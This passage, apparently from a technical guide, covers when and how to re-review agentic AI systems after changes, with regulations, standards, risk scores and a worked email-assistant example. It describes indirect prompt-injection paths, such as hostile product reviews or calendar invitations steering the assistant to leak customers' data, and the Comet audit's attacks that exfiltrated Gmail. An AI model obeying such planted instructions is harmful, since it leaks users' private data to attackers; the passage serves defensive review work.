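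Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, and going through the whole registry at regular intervals to pick up new entries and anything missed. In the last 30 days of the study, about 39 descriptions changed each day. A full pass would require roughly 2,700 checks a day to finish in a week, or 630 a day to finish in a month. An operator with 50 servers could check them all at every connection, since comparing hashes takes almost no computation, and would not need a ranking.

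These results apply to registry descriptions, and nobody has yet measured how often live tools should be rechecked. Another risk is relying on outdated verdicts. Of the 18,543 verdicts stored by Bharti's screening service, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. In 368 cases, the supplier had changed the text after the check. In the other 379, the service had checked an outdated copy of the registry, so the verdict was out of date from the start. The service now rejects any copy more than 24 hours old.

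## When must a system be reviewed again?

A program can compare hashes at every connection, but a security review takes people days or weeks, so an operator has to decide when to repeat it. The operator can schedule reviews at a fixed interval, such as every 90 days, or name *review triggers*, which are changes or events that require a new review regardless of the schedule.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, uses an invented example to show the danger of checking an agent's permissions only when it is first deployed. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and changes contracts and approves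 payments without setting off an alert. A better first review would have helped, because the permissions were too broad from the start, but it could not have found the other agents' reliance, which developed later.

### Review by calendar

Suppose a company reviews its email assistant every 90 days, and two changes a week are relevant to security, counting both its own and its suppliers'. The number that arrive between reviews is

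2 × 90 ÷ 7 ≈ 26

The number of unreviewed changes in force rises from zero just after a review to 26 just before the next, and averages about 13. A change is in force for an average of 45 days before it is reviewed.

| Time between reviews | Changes between reviews | Average number in force unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 104 | 52 |
| 90 days | 26 | 13 |
| 30 days | 9 | 4 |
| 7 days | 2 | 1 |

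These figures assume that changes arrive evenly, nobody reverses them, and each review takes no time and covers the whole system. Reversals would lower the average. Uneven arrival could raise or lower it. For example, if teams hold back their changes until a review is over and then release them together, the average approaches 26. Review time always raises the average. If reviewers need two weeks and examine the system as it stood on the first day, the average rises from 13 to about 17.

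Two changes a week is also an assumption, but not an excessive one. At the rate Bharti measured, a company with 50 MCP servers would see about 22 changes a month in their registry entries alone, though few of those would be worth reviewing.

Most of the 13 changes will be harmless, so the number is a count of unchecked changes rather than a measure of danger. But it leaves out combinations of changes. Twenty-six changes form 325 pairs, not counting pairs with older parts of the system.

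Halving the interval between reviews halves the exposure but doubles the work. Even on a weekly schedule, a dangerous change goes live before reviewers look at it. If the company gives its assistant a web tool the day after a quarterly review, the new theft paths stay open for 89 days before the next review is due.

### Review by trigger

A trigger can stop a change before it goes live. If every relevant change triggered a review before release, no unreviewed change would go live, but the company would need 104 reviews a year. Triggers therefore usually have a threshold, and small changes below it don't lead to a review. Triggers fail in three situations.

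Reviews triggered by a company's change tickets miss any change that has no ticket, such as a supplier's unannounced update, a sentence that the assistant saves to its own memory, or Google's decision to let published Maps keys give access to Gemini.

*Small changes add up.* Suppose the company requires a review whenever one change adds more than three theft paths. Adding the web tool would take the original assistant from 4 paths to 12 and trigger a review. Each new untrusted source adds only 2 paths, so the company could connect five, one a month, and reach 14 paths without a review. The company can prevent this by comparing each new configuration with the last one reviewers approved. The second new source would then bring the total increase to 4 and trigger a review.

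*Attackers learn something new.* The parts that made EchoLeak possible were in place before researchers worked out how to connect them. If a customer's Copilot had not changed, a rule to review it after changes would not have triggered a review. An operator can also review a system when a new attack is published, but somebody has to follow the research and recognise which attacks apply. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise updating risk models as attackers' methods develop. They also warn that the standard catalogues focus on language models' weaknesses and may not cover some attacks specific to agents.

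### Why most schemes use both

Suppose the triggers catch 90 per cent of relevant changes, and reviewers deal with those before release. The triggers would then miss one change every five weeks. Without scheduled reviews, about 10 missed changes would accumulate after one year and 21 after two. Adding a review every 90 days would keep the number to about 3 at most and 1.3 on average. The 90 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured how many changes such triggers catch, but without scheduled reviews, missed changes accumulate at any catch rate below 100 per cent.

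A periodic review can catch changes that should have triggered a review but didn't, provided reviewers inspect the running system and compare it with the approved configuration. If they work from the company's change records, they will miss those changes too. A periodic review can also catch the gradual accumulation of small changes and new attack methods, although perhaps months late.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, combines monthly reports and annual assessments with a separate process for significant changes, as set out in its *Continuous Monitoring Playbook*.

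### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3 defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose.

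Those requirements include cybersecurity, so an unplanned switch to a model that is easier to attack could count. Planned changes do not count. Article 43 expressly excludes them for systems that keep learning after sale, provided the technical documentation includes them. This gives providers a reason to plan ahead. But a provider could plan to adopt each new version of a model before anyone knows how well it resists attack, and it is unclear whether such an open-ended plan would qualify.

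Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The email assistant is probably outside these rules, because answering customers' questions is not in itself a high-risk use.

California's 2025 law SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

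The law largely lets large developers decide what counts as "substantially modified", but their frameworks must explain how they decide. It does not require a company that only uses one of their models to review anything when the company adds a tool.

### What standards and certification rules require

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must apply and others may adopt. Control CM-4, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CM-04 Impact Analyses*, requires an organisation to analyse changes of any size for their effects on security and privacy before making them. An extension, reproduced in SPARTA's *CM-4(2)*, requires a check after the change that the affected controls still work. Federal agencies must apply this extension to systems that NIST's scheme rates as moderate or high impact. Another control, CA-7, requires continuous monitoring at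 intervals that the organisation sets, so the catalogue also combines scheduled checks with checks triggered by changes.

An impact analysis is more limited than a security review, because it may properly conclude that nothing needs testing again. The people who do it must have the expertise to judge the change. When the change is a new model, the analysis must also include tests, because nobody could have worked out from a description of Opus 4.8 that attacks on screen control would succeed about 15 times as often as against Opus 4.7.

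NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI through *overlays*, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. In a draft outline from January, NIST (2026) selected CM-4 for its overlay on predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen CVs, and proposed adding continuous monitoring and formal change control. An overlay for agents is due later, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (NIST, 2025), lists only the outline and a concept paper from 2025. NIST gave the project this name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

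ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The organisation chooses the interval and decides which changes are significant.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *should* treat a major update as if it were a new version of the model and test its security afresh. ETSI does not define "major". Several of its provisions on particular changes are stricter:

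- Developers and operators *shall* extend their threat modelling to the risks of any new or altered setting.
- They *shall* assess the risks of external components and of the permissions they give the system.
- They *shall* run evaluations again on any released model they intend to use.
- Operators *shall* tell users before they update a model.

An operator can therefore be required to examine a small change of settings, while its supplier is only advised to retest after a major update. To address changes that triggers tend to miss, ETSI also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts and offer customers previews and versioned interfaces, and that both developers and operators watch for gradual shifts in behaviour.

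FedRAMP has the most detailed rules. For years a cloud provider had to ask the government's permission to make significant changes. In February 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the programme opened to all providers an alternative in which they notify their government customers instead. FedRAMP takes its definition of a significant change from another NIST publication, SP 800-37, as one likely to "substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The provider then sorts the change into one of the categories in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026):

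| Category | Example | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | None |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects customer data in a new way, for instance through a new outside service | 30 and 10 business days before the change, then within 5 after finishing it and 5 after verifying it |

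FedRAMP treats a significant change as adaptive by default if it is neither routine nor transformative. A change that would move the service to a different certification class requires a new assessment. In an emergency, the provider may make the change first and give notice afterwards. The rules are optional for most certified services until January 2027, with grace periods after that. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked the requirement to sort changes into these categories to NIST's CM-4 control.

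Each notice must include a copy of the impact analysis, so the customer's reviewers learn of a change they would otherwise not have heard about. For models, though, the notice may come too late. FedRAMP's example is an added model, which customers may be free to ignore. But a provider could reasonably also class replacing a model with its successor as adaptive, since like-for-like replacements are on the adaptive list. A customer might then use the new model for two weeks before hearing of it. At the other extreme, 30 business days is six weeks, as long as the interval between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

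### What official advice adds

The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is not binding. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and one of the six authors, announced it on 1 May. The guidance recommends regular security assessments, including attacks by the organisation's own testers, but it sets no interval for them and does not define what counts as a major change.

The most useful advice on change from ASD's ACSC and its partners is to test a system in several configurations from the start. They recommend evaluating agents with different tools, models and access, such as web search or the ability to run code, and with and without other agents present. An operator that has already tested its email assistant with a web tool has less to do when it adds one, if the rest of the system hasn't changed.

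The agencies also recommend limiting agents to approved tools and versions, verifying these regularly, and comparing the register of approved agents with those running. This comparison can reveal undeclared changes between full reviews. They also want the software to check an agent's permissions on every request, because an attacker can exploit an out-of-date approval if the software checks only at start-up.

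The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps this limit. Going beyond the limit can serve as a trigger for another review. For example, a company that approved its assistant for answering questions should review it again before letting it pay refunds.

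### The same two changes under each text

Suppose the operator of the email assistant first replaces the model with a newer version and then adds the web tool. The table applies each text to both changes. The FedRAMP row applies if the operator sells the assistant to federal agencies as part of a certified service. The categories in that row are a judgement because FedRAMP does not discuss these exact cases.

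| Text | Status | Newer model | Web tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | No duty unless the assistant is high-risk | No duty unless the assistant is high-risk |
| SB 53 | Law | No duty for the operator; the model's developer publishes a report | No duty |
| SP 800-53 | Mandatory for US agencies, otherwise voluntary | Analyse the impact first | Analyse the impact first |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Assess the risks if the company considers the change significant | Assess the risks if the company considers the change significant |
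| ETSI | Voluntary standard | Run evaluations again and tell users first | Extend the threat model and assess the new permissions |
| FedRAMP | Condition of certification | Probably adaptive: notify afterwards | Probably transformative: notify six weeks before |
| ASD's ACSC | Advice | Evaluate with the new model | Evaluate with the new tool and add it to the approved list |

Under the two laws, this operator can make both changes without a review. Of the other texts, SP 800-53 sets no threshold for a new review, FedRAMP's threshold depends on the likely effect on security, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice to the organisation. The EU AI Act compares the change with what the provider originally assessed, which is closest to the principle that findings hold only for the configuration reviewed. None of them sets a measurable limit, such as a specified rise in the attack success rate.

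Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared regulations and standards for AI in drug development and found a related gap. The texts broadly agreed that change control and monitoring are needed, but did not specify minimum requirements for controlling tool permissions or changes to how an agent's steps are organised.

### Scoring a change

Burugupalli and colleagues propose a risk score that determines how thoroughly an organisation should check an agent and what should make it check again. The score is

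R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 for looking up information to 10 for changing its own behaviour over time. The other factors start at 1 and rise if the agent's actions are hard to undo, its workings are hard to follow, or patients could suffer. A score below 5 is low, 5 to under 10 is moderate, 10 to under 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical. Effects on patients can also set a minimum category regardless of the score.

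Suppose an agent that recommends hospitals for a clinical trial has an autonomy of 6. Its advice is easy to reject and to trace, and it affects patients only indirectly, so its score is 6 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 7.5, a moderate risk. The company then lets it send follow-up messages to the hospitals by itself. Autonomy rises to 7, and the reversibility factor rises to 1.25 because nobody can fully take back a sent message. The new score is 7 × 1.25 × 1 × 1.25 = 10.9, a high risk, so the company has to produce more evidence that the agent is safe.

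The method makes clear which changes matter. Burugupalli and colleagues base autonomy on everything the agent could plausibly reach with its credentials and connections if a control failed, so a password that gives more access can raise an agent's score even if its tools stay the same. An inventory of tools would miss that change. They also say that an organisation should reconsider the category if an agent gains the ability to write data or trigger actions.

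However, the score would not change with a new model if autonomy and the other three factors stayed the same. An upgrade that made attacks 15 times as likely to succeed would leave the agent in the same category, so the organisation needs a separate review trigger for model upgrades. Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are illustrative, and an organisation that chose other multipliers would set different category boundaries.

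### How deep should the review be?

A scheme with three depths of review is more workable than a full review after every trigger, which would soon give staff a reason not to report changes. In a *light* check, the operator records the change and repeats a standard set of attack tests. In a *partial* review, reviewers also re-examine the changed part and whatever it connects to. In a *full* review, they reassess the threats, permissions and defences of the whole system. None of the texts above ranks the following six changes this way, so the middle column is inferred from the evidence on how each kind of change affects security.

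| Change | Depth of review (inference) | What a source requires or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a prompt | Light; partial if the new wording gives the agent more freedom to act | ETSI: developers should log changes to system prompts |
| New read-only source | Partial; full if outsiders can write to it and the agent can send data out | ASD's ACSC: outside data can bring in indirect prompt injections |
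| New outbound tool | Full | FedRAMP: an AI capability that affects customer data in a new way is transformative |
| Wider permission | Partial; full if the agent can now change data or read other people's | Burugupalli and colleagues: reconsider the risk category if the agent gains write access |
| New model | Partial, with every attack test repeated | ETSI: evaluate released models again before using them |
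| New agent connection | Full, including the other agent's tools and data | ASD's ACSC: set strict boundaries where one agent hands work to another |

A new tool that can send data out of the system needs a full review because an attacker who controls any untrusted source could use it to steal data from any private store. A new read-only source usually adds fewer ways to steal data, and a source that only staff can write to may add none.

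Replacing a system's model requires only a partial review, because reviewers can keep the findings that don't depend on the model. The attack tests still have to cover the whole system, because hostile text can reach the new model from any source it reads.

Changes to prompt wording are the hardest to classify. Operators may revise a prompt several times a week, and a full review each time would be excessive. But the instruction to settle customers' problems completely was harmless when the operator wrote it and became dangerous once the assistant had a refund tool. When that tool is added, the reviewer should therefore read all the prompt changes since the last full review, including those that passed a light check.

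## What does a review of a changed system consist of?

Most of the work in a full review is establishing what the system now contains, how it differs from the approved version, and which earlier findings no longer hold. Reading through old prompt changes is only a small part of the review.

The email assistant can serve as an example. Its operator plans one release with two changes, a newer model and a calendar connector that lets customers book a call with staff. The connector is an MCP server that another company wrote and runs. In the approved version, three limits on replies and searches left no path for stealing another customer's data. Because the connector can send data out, the release needs a full review, which has seven steps:

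| Step | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the parts | Code, settings and the running system | Every component, with its version and permissions | The list covers software but not what the agent may do |
| 2. Compare with the last approved list | Both lists | Every difference, declared or not | Reviewers rely on the release note |
| 3. Redraw data flows and trust boundaries | The differences and the old diagram | A current diagram | The diagram stops at the company's own systems |
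| 4. Find new paths and wider permissions | The diagram and a list of possible attackers | Each path, with whatever blocks it | Reviewers judge each part alone |
| 5. Choose tests | Open paths and doubtful findings | Tests with a pass mark | The team repeats old tests and adds none for the new paths |
| 6. Decide | Test results and remaining risks | Approval, approval with limits, or refusal | A fixed release date decides the matter |
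| 7. Record | The decision | Conditions, owner, expiry dates and a way to reverse the change | Nobody owns the conditions |

Studies support the failures given for the first and fourth steps. The other failures are judgements about where each step is most likely to go wrong.

### Listing the parts

Many software companies already keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the packages in a program and their versions. An SBOM for the new release would list the library that connects to the calendar server, but not the assistant's new ability to delete a colleague's appointments.

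*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes recording such powers in a structured file that refers to the SBOM for packages and adds fields for the agent. For each tool, the file records the source, description, permissions, side effects and risk level. Other fields cover how much the agent may do without a person, which actions need approval, which inputs the operator trusts, what the memory keeps, what the credentials allow and which events the logs capture. The file stores only hashes of the prompts, so a company can share it without revealing the prompts themselves.

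Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands, and the format suited all of them. Seven of the 13 combined high autonomy with high-risk tools. The agents scored poorly on whether investigators could reconstruct an incident, with coding agents averaging 34.6 out of 100 and agents that search documents averaging 21.0.

Two other results are weaker evidence for the inventory. It had the fields needed to notice every applicable category of risk in a library of 52 scenarios, while an SBOM had them for 10.5 per cent. But Dutta and Moharir designed the fields with these risks in mind, so the full coverage is unsurprising. They also calculated a risk score for each agent using two formulas. The rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", for only 6 of the 13 agents (46 per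 cent). They recommend using the score to decide what to examine first, not to certify an agent.

An inventory of this kind depends on the accuracy of its declarations, but some of the information can come from the code instead. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads the source code of agents built with five common toolkits and maps which tools, memory and other agents each one can use. In the paper's example, a research agent that can search the web may hand work to a second agent that can send email. Ordinary code analysis misses this link because the toolkit creates it and neither agent calls the other directly.

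On a sample of 100 projects, AgentFlow found 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. Cisco's inventory tool found 141 components and 22 links. Trusera's produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, with no agents, tools or links. A longer list is not necessarily more accurate. Without links, though, a reviewer can see that an email tool exists but not which agent can use it.

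Wang and colleagues also ran AgentFlow on 5,399 public projects. In 238 of them (4.4 per cent), it reported that text in an agent's prompt could influence a risky tool. They checked 100 of its warnings by hand and confirmed 73. In most of the other 27, the prompt could influence the tool, but the tool could do little harm, such as a calculator. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and found 9 risks that AgentFlow had missed.

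Some of those misses occurred because the program attached its tools while running, which is common in systems whose architecture keeps changing. Reviewers also can't tell from the assistant's code what a remote connector offers, so they have to connect to the server and copy its full tool definitions into the list. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) adds that a server's approval settings affect what the agent does, so the list should include those too.

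Researchers have proposed several formats for such records. Chu gives a sample entry for an MCP server that lists its version, hash, permissions, signature and last audit date, but presents it only as a concept and provides no software to produce it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) records similar details for an agent's skills in CycloneDX, an inventory format that vulnerability-management programs can already read.

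### Comparing with the last approved list

For the email assistant, the two lists look like this:

| Part | Approved version | Proposed release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A, dated version | Model B, dated version |
| Reasoning before acting | On | Off (Model B's default) |
| Instructions | Version 14 | Version 15, with rules for appointments |
| Tools | Search orders, search correspondence, send reply | Also find free times, and read, create, change and delete events |
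| Text from outsiders | Emails, product reviews | Also calendar invitations, and the connector's descriptions and answers |
| Credentials | Read orders; read mailbox and reply | Also read and edit every staff calendar |
| Companies that receive data | Model provider | Also the connector's supplier |
| Actions without human approval | Replies | Replies and all calendar actions |
| Logs | Every tool call | Every tool call except calendar ones |

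The release note lists two changes, but every row differs. Nobody decided to switch off reasoning, though doing so can make a model easier or harder to attack. Nobody decided to let the assistant edit every calendar either. The developer granted that access while following the supplier's installation guide.

A program can make this comparison. Dutta and Moharir tested one by making 33 changes to their inventories, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval or switching off a log. The program found all 33 and classified them correctly. This was an easy test, because each change altered a field in the file. The program would miss a change that nobody entered in the inventory, so reviewers also need to compare the new inventory with the running system.

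Although the model takes up one row, it accounts for much of the testing. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating a model update as a security event, and testing searchable document collections for planted text and wrong access rights whenever those collections change.

### Redrawing data flows and trust boundaries

The security firm Trail of Bits (2025) designed its threat-modelling method, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), partly to make later updates easy. Its *Continuous TRAIL*, published in March 2025, explains how a client's own staff can keep the threat model current after the consultants leave.

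The firm doesn't expect staff to maintain every table in its report. While a system is still developing, it recommends keeping four things up to date:

- the trust zones, which are groups of components that an intruder could reach together
- the possible attackers
- the connections between trust zones
- the assumptions on which the system's security rests

Waiting until the design settles to make a detailed list of components suits ordinary software better than agents. An agent's tools and models may never settle, so its operator should keep the list while they change.

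To decide which zone a new component belongs in, reviewers ask whether someone who gained access to another component in a zone would automatically gain access to the new one. If so, it belongs in that zone. An intruder in the company's order database would not automatically gain access to the supplier's calendar server, so the connector needs its own zone.

The new diagram has two more kinds of attacker: anyone who controls the supplier's server, whether an employee or an intruder, and anyone who can send a member of staff a calendar invitation. It also has new connections in both directions between the assistant and the connector, and from the connector to the company's calendars. The old threat model rested on the assumption that data leaves only in a reply to the customer who wrote in, which is no longer true.

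All this may amount to a few lines of configuration, while rewriting the part that formats emails could change thousands of lines without changing the diagram. In a 2026 USENIX Security talk, *Detecting Security Posture Drift in AI-Driven Software Development via Continuous Threat Modeling*, Ravindra therefore proposes comparing threat models rather than code. A program derives a threat model from each version's code, infrastructure and settings, then reports changes to the attack surface, trust boundaries, privileges and flows of sensitive data. The comparison is meant to show whether the deployed system still matches the security its designers intended, even when the new code has no conventional flaw.

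Ravindra's abstract mentions real examples but reports no measurements, so the method is still a proposal. Its reliability would depend on how completely the program can derive the model. The risks that AgentFlow missed suggest that agents will be difficult to model, and the program cannot access a remote supplier's code at all.

### Finding new paths and wider permissions

Trail of Bits suggests asking the following about each new connection:

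- Does it break an earlier assumption?
- Does it cross a trust boundary, and if so, what protects it?
- Can attackers whom nobody had considered use it?
- Does it give a known attacker new privileges, new data or a new way to reach the outside?

The table below shows the answers to these questions for the connector. It follows the earlier path count, with the three limits still in force, but leaves out data the attacker could get without planting any text.

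| Who plants the text | Data that can leave in a reply | Data that can leave through the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| A customer, in an email | Calendar entries | Calendar entries |
| Anyone, in a product review | None | Orders, correspondence, calendar entries |
| Anyone, in a calendar invitation | None | Orders, correspondence, calendar entries |
| The supplier, in a tool description or answer | None | Orders, correspondence |

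The release opens ten paths where there were none. Most of them exist because the assistant can send an invitation, with notes, to any address. For example, a hostile review could lead it to invite the attacker to a "call" whose notes contain an honest customer's orders. The supplier doesn't need an outside address, because every calendar request passes through its server. The supplier can also read the calendars directly with the credential it holds, without deceiving the model.

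The permissions are also too wide. To book a call, the assistant only needs to find a free time and add an event. The release also lets it change and delete events, so a hostile email might cause it to cancel the next day's appointments. The table would not include this risk because it covers only theft.

Reviewers can close the ten paths in three stages. In the first, the connector is limited to showing whether staff are free, without titles or notes, and the assistant loses the tools for reading, changing and deleting events. This leaves four paths. In the second, the harness always sets the invited address to that of the customer who wrote in, which leaves two paths, both involving the supplier. In the third, the assistant can choose only a time and a type of call, and the harness writes the rest from a fixed template. No paths remain because the supplier no longer receives free text from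 the model.

A review that assessed the calendar, the email tool and the order database separately would have missed most of this. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) observes that threat modelling usually lists threats one at a time, and proposes joining them into paths that lead to an attacker's goal. It scores the paths with CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The scores don't always help rank the paths, since three quite different routes to one goal all score 7.5.

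Established methods can also overlook whole categories of risk. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three published methods to a real system that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. They compared the results with a widely used list of ten risks for language-model applications. One method missed prompt injection, the most obvious danger for a system that reads strangers' emails. None of the three identified supply-chain weaknesses or excessive agency (giving a model more power than its task requires), and the calendar connector has both problems.

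The study covered one system at one company, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues had to judge which of the ten risks each finding matched. It is still a good reason to check the result of any method against a separate list. To find out what a method misses, researchers usually compare its threat model with an expert's, which may have gaps of its own. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) suggests applying the method to an application with deliberate flaws and counting how many it covers. A company could test its own reviewers in the same way.

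### Choosing the tests

Reviewers need different tests for a fixed limit and for a model's resistance to attack. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes *deterministic* controls from *probabilistic* ones. A deterministic control, such as a rule in the harness about who may receive an invitation, gives the same result whatever the model has read. A probabilistic control, such as training a model to ignore planted instructions or using a classifier to detect them, works some of the time.

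The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes four layers of an agent: the model, the safeguards around it, the harness and the tools. Failures in the model and harness are hard to predict. Limits on the tools and on the environment where the agent runs are easier to enforce, and they determine how much damage a successful attack can do. The Forum therefore advises operators not to rely only on detecting attacks, and to place fixed limits where the model cannot override them. It calls its overview preliminary. The overview is based on discussions with security experts and includes no experiment.

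For the email assistant, the reviewers order five tests:

| Question | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant invite a stranger? | Send the harness a request with an outside address | The harness refuses or replaces the address |
| Can the connector read event titles? | Request one with the connector's credential | The calendar service refuses |
| Is Model B easier to trick than Model A? | Try the same hostile emails and reviews on both, without the connector | Attacks succeed no more often against Model B |
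| Does the connector make Model B easier to trick? | Repeat the attacks with the connector, adding hostile tool descriptions and answers | Attacks succeed no more often than without it |
| Does the assistant book calls that nobody requested? | Send ordinary emails that mention a date | It makes no booking |

The first two tests bypass the model and give a definite answer. The next two measure a rate, so the result depends on how many attempts the testers make. The last involves no attacker and checks whether the new instructions and the new tool are harmful in combination.

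Testing Model B with and without the connector helps the reviewers find the cause of a failure. It also means that if problems appear after the release, the operator can disconnect the connector and still have a tested system. Nobody has tested Model A with the connector, so an operator who wants the old model back must reverse the whole release.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends trying an unvetted tool in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, before giving it real data. Here the reviewers use invented customers and an empty calendar, and record every request that reaches the connector. Some developers keep directories of vetted tools. A listing may reduce the reviewers' work, but it cannot cover the permissions that this company grants.

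A diagram can lead to useful tests, as it did when Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to audit its AI browser, Comet, before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how the testers divided the system into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They noticed that the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history moved data between the two. A hostile page might therefore use those tools to take data from any site where the user was logged in.

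The testers then built five attacks that sent the user's Gmail messages to an outside server after the user asked for a summary of a web page. In one, the page told the assistant to collect three fragments of an article, the first of which redirected it to Gmail. Another worked only because of the testers' accidental spelling mistakes. After they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent. A system can therefore pass by luck if each attack is tested with only one wording.

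The method succeeded on a real product in the Comet audit, but the account comes from the firm that sells the method. No second team worked without a diagram, so the audit does not show how much the diagram contributed.

### Deciding and recording the decision

The reviewers of the email assistant consider asking a member of staff to confirm each booking. The Frontier Model Forum regards confirmation as a core safeguard for serious or irreversible actions, but warns that it creates only an illusion of oversight when people approve requests without checking them. The reviewers decide not to require confirmation because the harness will set the recipient of every invitation.

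They would like the fixed template in place before the release, but the developers need another month to build it. The reviewers approve the release on these conditions:

- **Before release:** Limit the connector's credential to free times on staff calendars and new events on one separate calendar. Remove the three unnecessary tools. Fill in the customer's address in the harness, log all calendar requests and switch reasoning back on. All five tests must then pass.
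- **Accepted risk:** For 30 days, the supplier could receive orders or correspondence in the notes of an appointment. The head of customer service accepts this risk. If the template is not ready after 30 days, the operator disconnects the connector.
- **Owner:** The lead developer of the assistant is responsible for every condition, and each has its own ticket.
- **Reversal:** The operator can disconnect the connector alone or return to the previous release. In both cases, it also cancels the connector's credential at the calendar service.
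- **New review:** The approval lapses if the connector's tool definitions or host change, or if anybody widens its credential.

Cancelling the credential matters because removing the tools from the harness alone would leave the supplier with access to the calendars. Even then, the company cannot recall invitations that customers have received, and it can only ask the supplier to delete data. The company can return to the previous release only until the provider retires Model A, so the record should include that date.

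Trail of Bits recommends recording why the team chose each remedy or accepted a risk. For any risk it can't remove, the team should also write down what to do if the harm occurs. Here, the team would cancel the credential, find the affected appointments in the log and inform the customers.

One reason to name an owner is that practitioners ask for one. Seven developers at the company that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied read the results of the three methods. They said that to use one regularly, they would want checklists, short training, links to their ticketing system and clear responsibility. They had not applied the methods themselves, so their answers are first impressions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also recommends an owner for each kind of change, in a table that lists the information to collect and the documents to produce. For instance, when a program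 detects a change to cloud settings, platform engineers and security architects must update the attack surface and open tickets for missing controls.

### What a periodic operational review adds

Three months later, the company reviews the assistant again, although nobody has proposed a change. A periodic operational review examines how the system has been running and whether people have followed earlier decisions. The agenda below is practical advice, and the findings are invented to continue the example.

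*Unused permissions.* The reviewers compare what the assistant may do with what it has done. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes recording, for each run, which skills were installed, which the harness offered to the model, which the model used and which the harness excluded. The same distinctions apply to permissions. The reviewers find in the log that the assistant has never used its permission to attach files to replies, and they remove it after checking with the owner that no yearly task needs it. The Frontier Model Forum discusses a stricter approach, in which an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it afterwards. The Forum lists this as an open question, partly because it is inconvenient for recurring work such as updating a calendar every day.

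*Expired exceptions.* The 30-day exception for the accepted risk expired two months ago. The developers have not finished the template, and the connector is still on. The reviewers can enforce the condition or renew the exception with a new date and a reason. If they do neither, the temporary risk becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The reviewers look for unknown agents by comparing the company's register of agents with the programs that use its credentials. They find that the sales team has copied the assistant to book product demonstrations. The copy uses the same calendar credential but a different harness, which lacks the rule about the customer's address. The copy can therefore send invitations to anyone, even though the approved assistant is still safe from a hostile review.

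*Incidents and near misses.* The harness has replaced an outside address in 11 invitations. No data reached a stranger, so nobody raised an alarm. Six of the 11 attempts came after the assistant read the same product review, which turns out to contain hidden instructions. The company deletes the product review and adds its text to the attack tests. The reviewers also consider attacks on other companies. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) recommends asking after a prominent incident whether the same kind of attack would work on one's own system. All of this requires good logs, and the low scores that Dutta and Moharir recorded suggest that many agents do not keep them.

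To check that earlier fixes still work, the reviewers repeat the two tests that have a definite answer, this time on the live system. If an update to the harness has overwritten the rule about addresses, a request to invite a stranger will now succeed, even though the ticket for that rule is still marked as closed.

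## How are attack tests repeated after a change, and what does a pass show?

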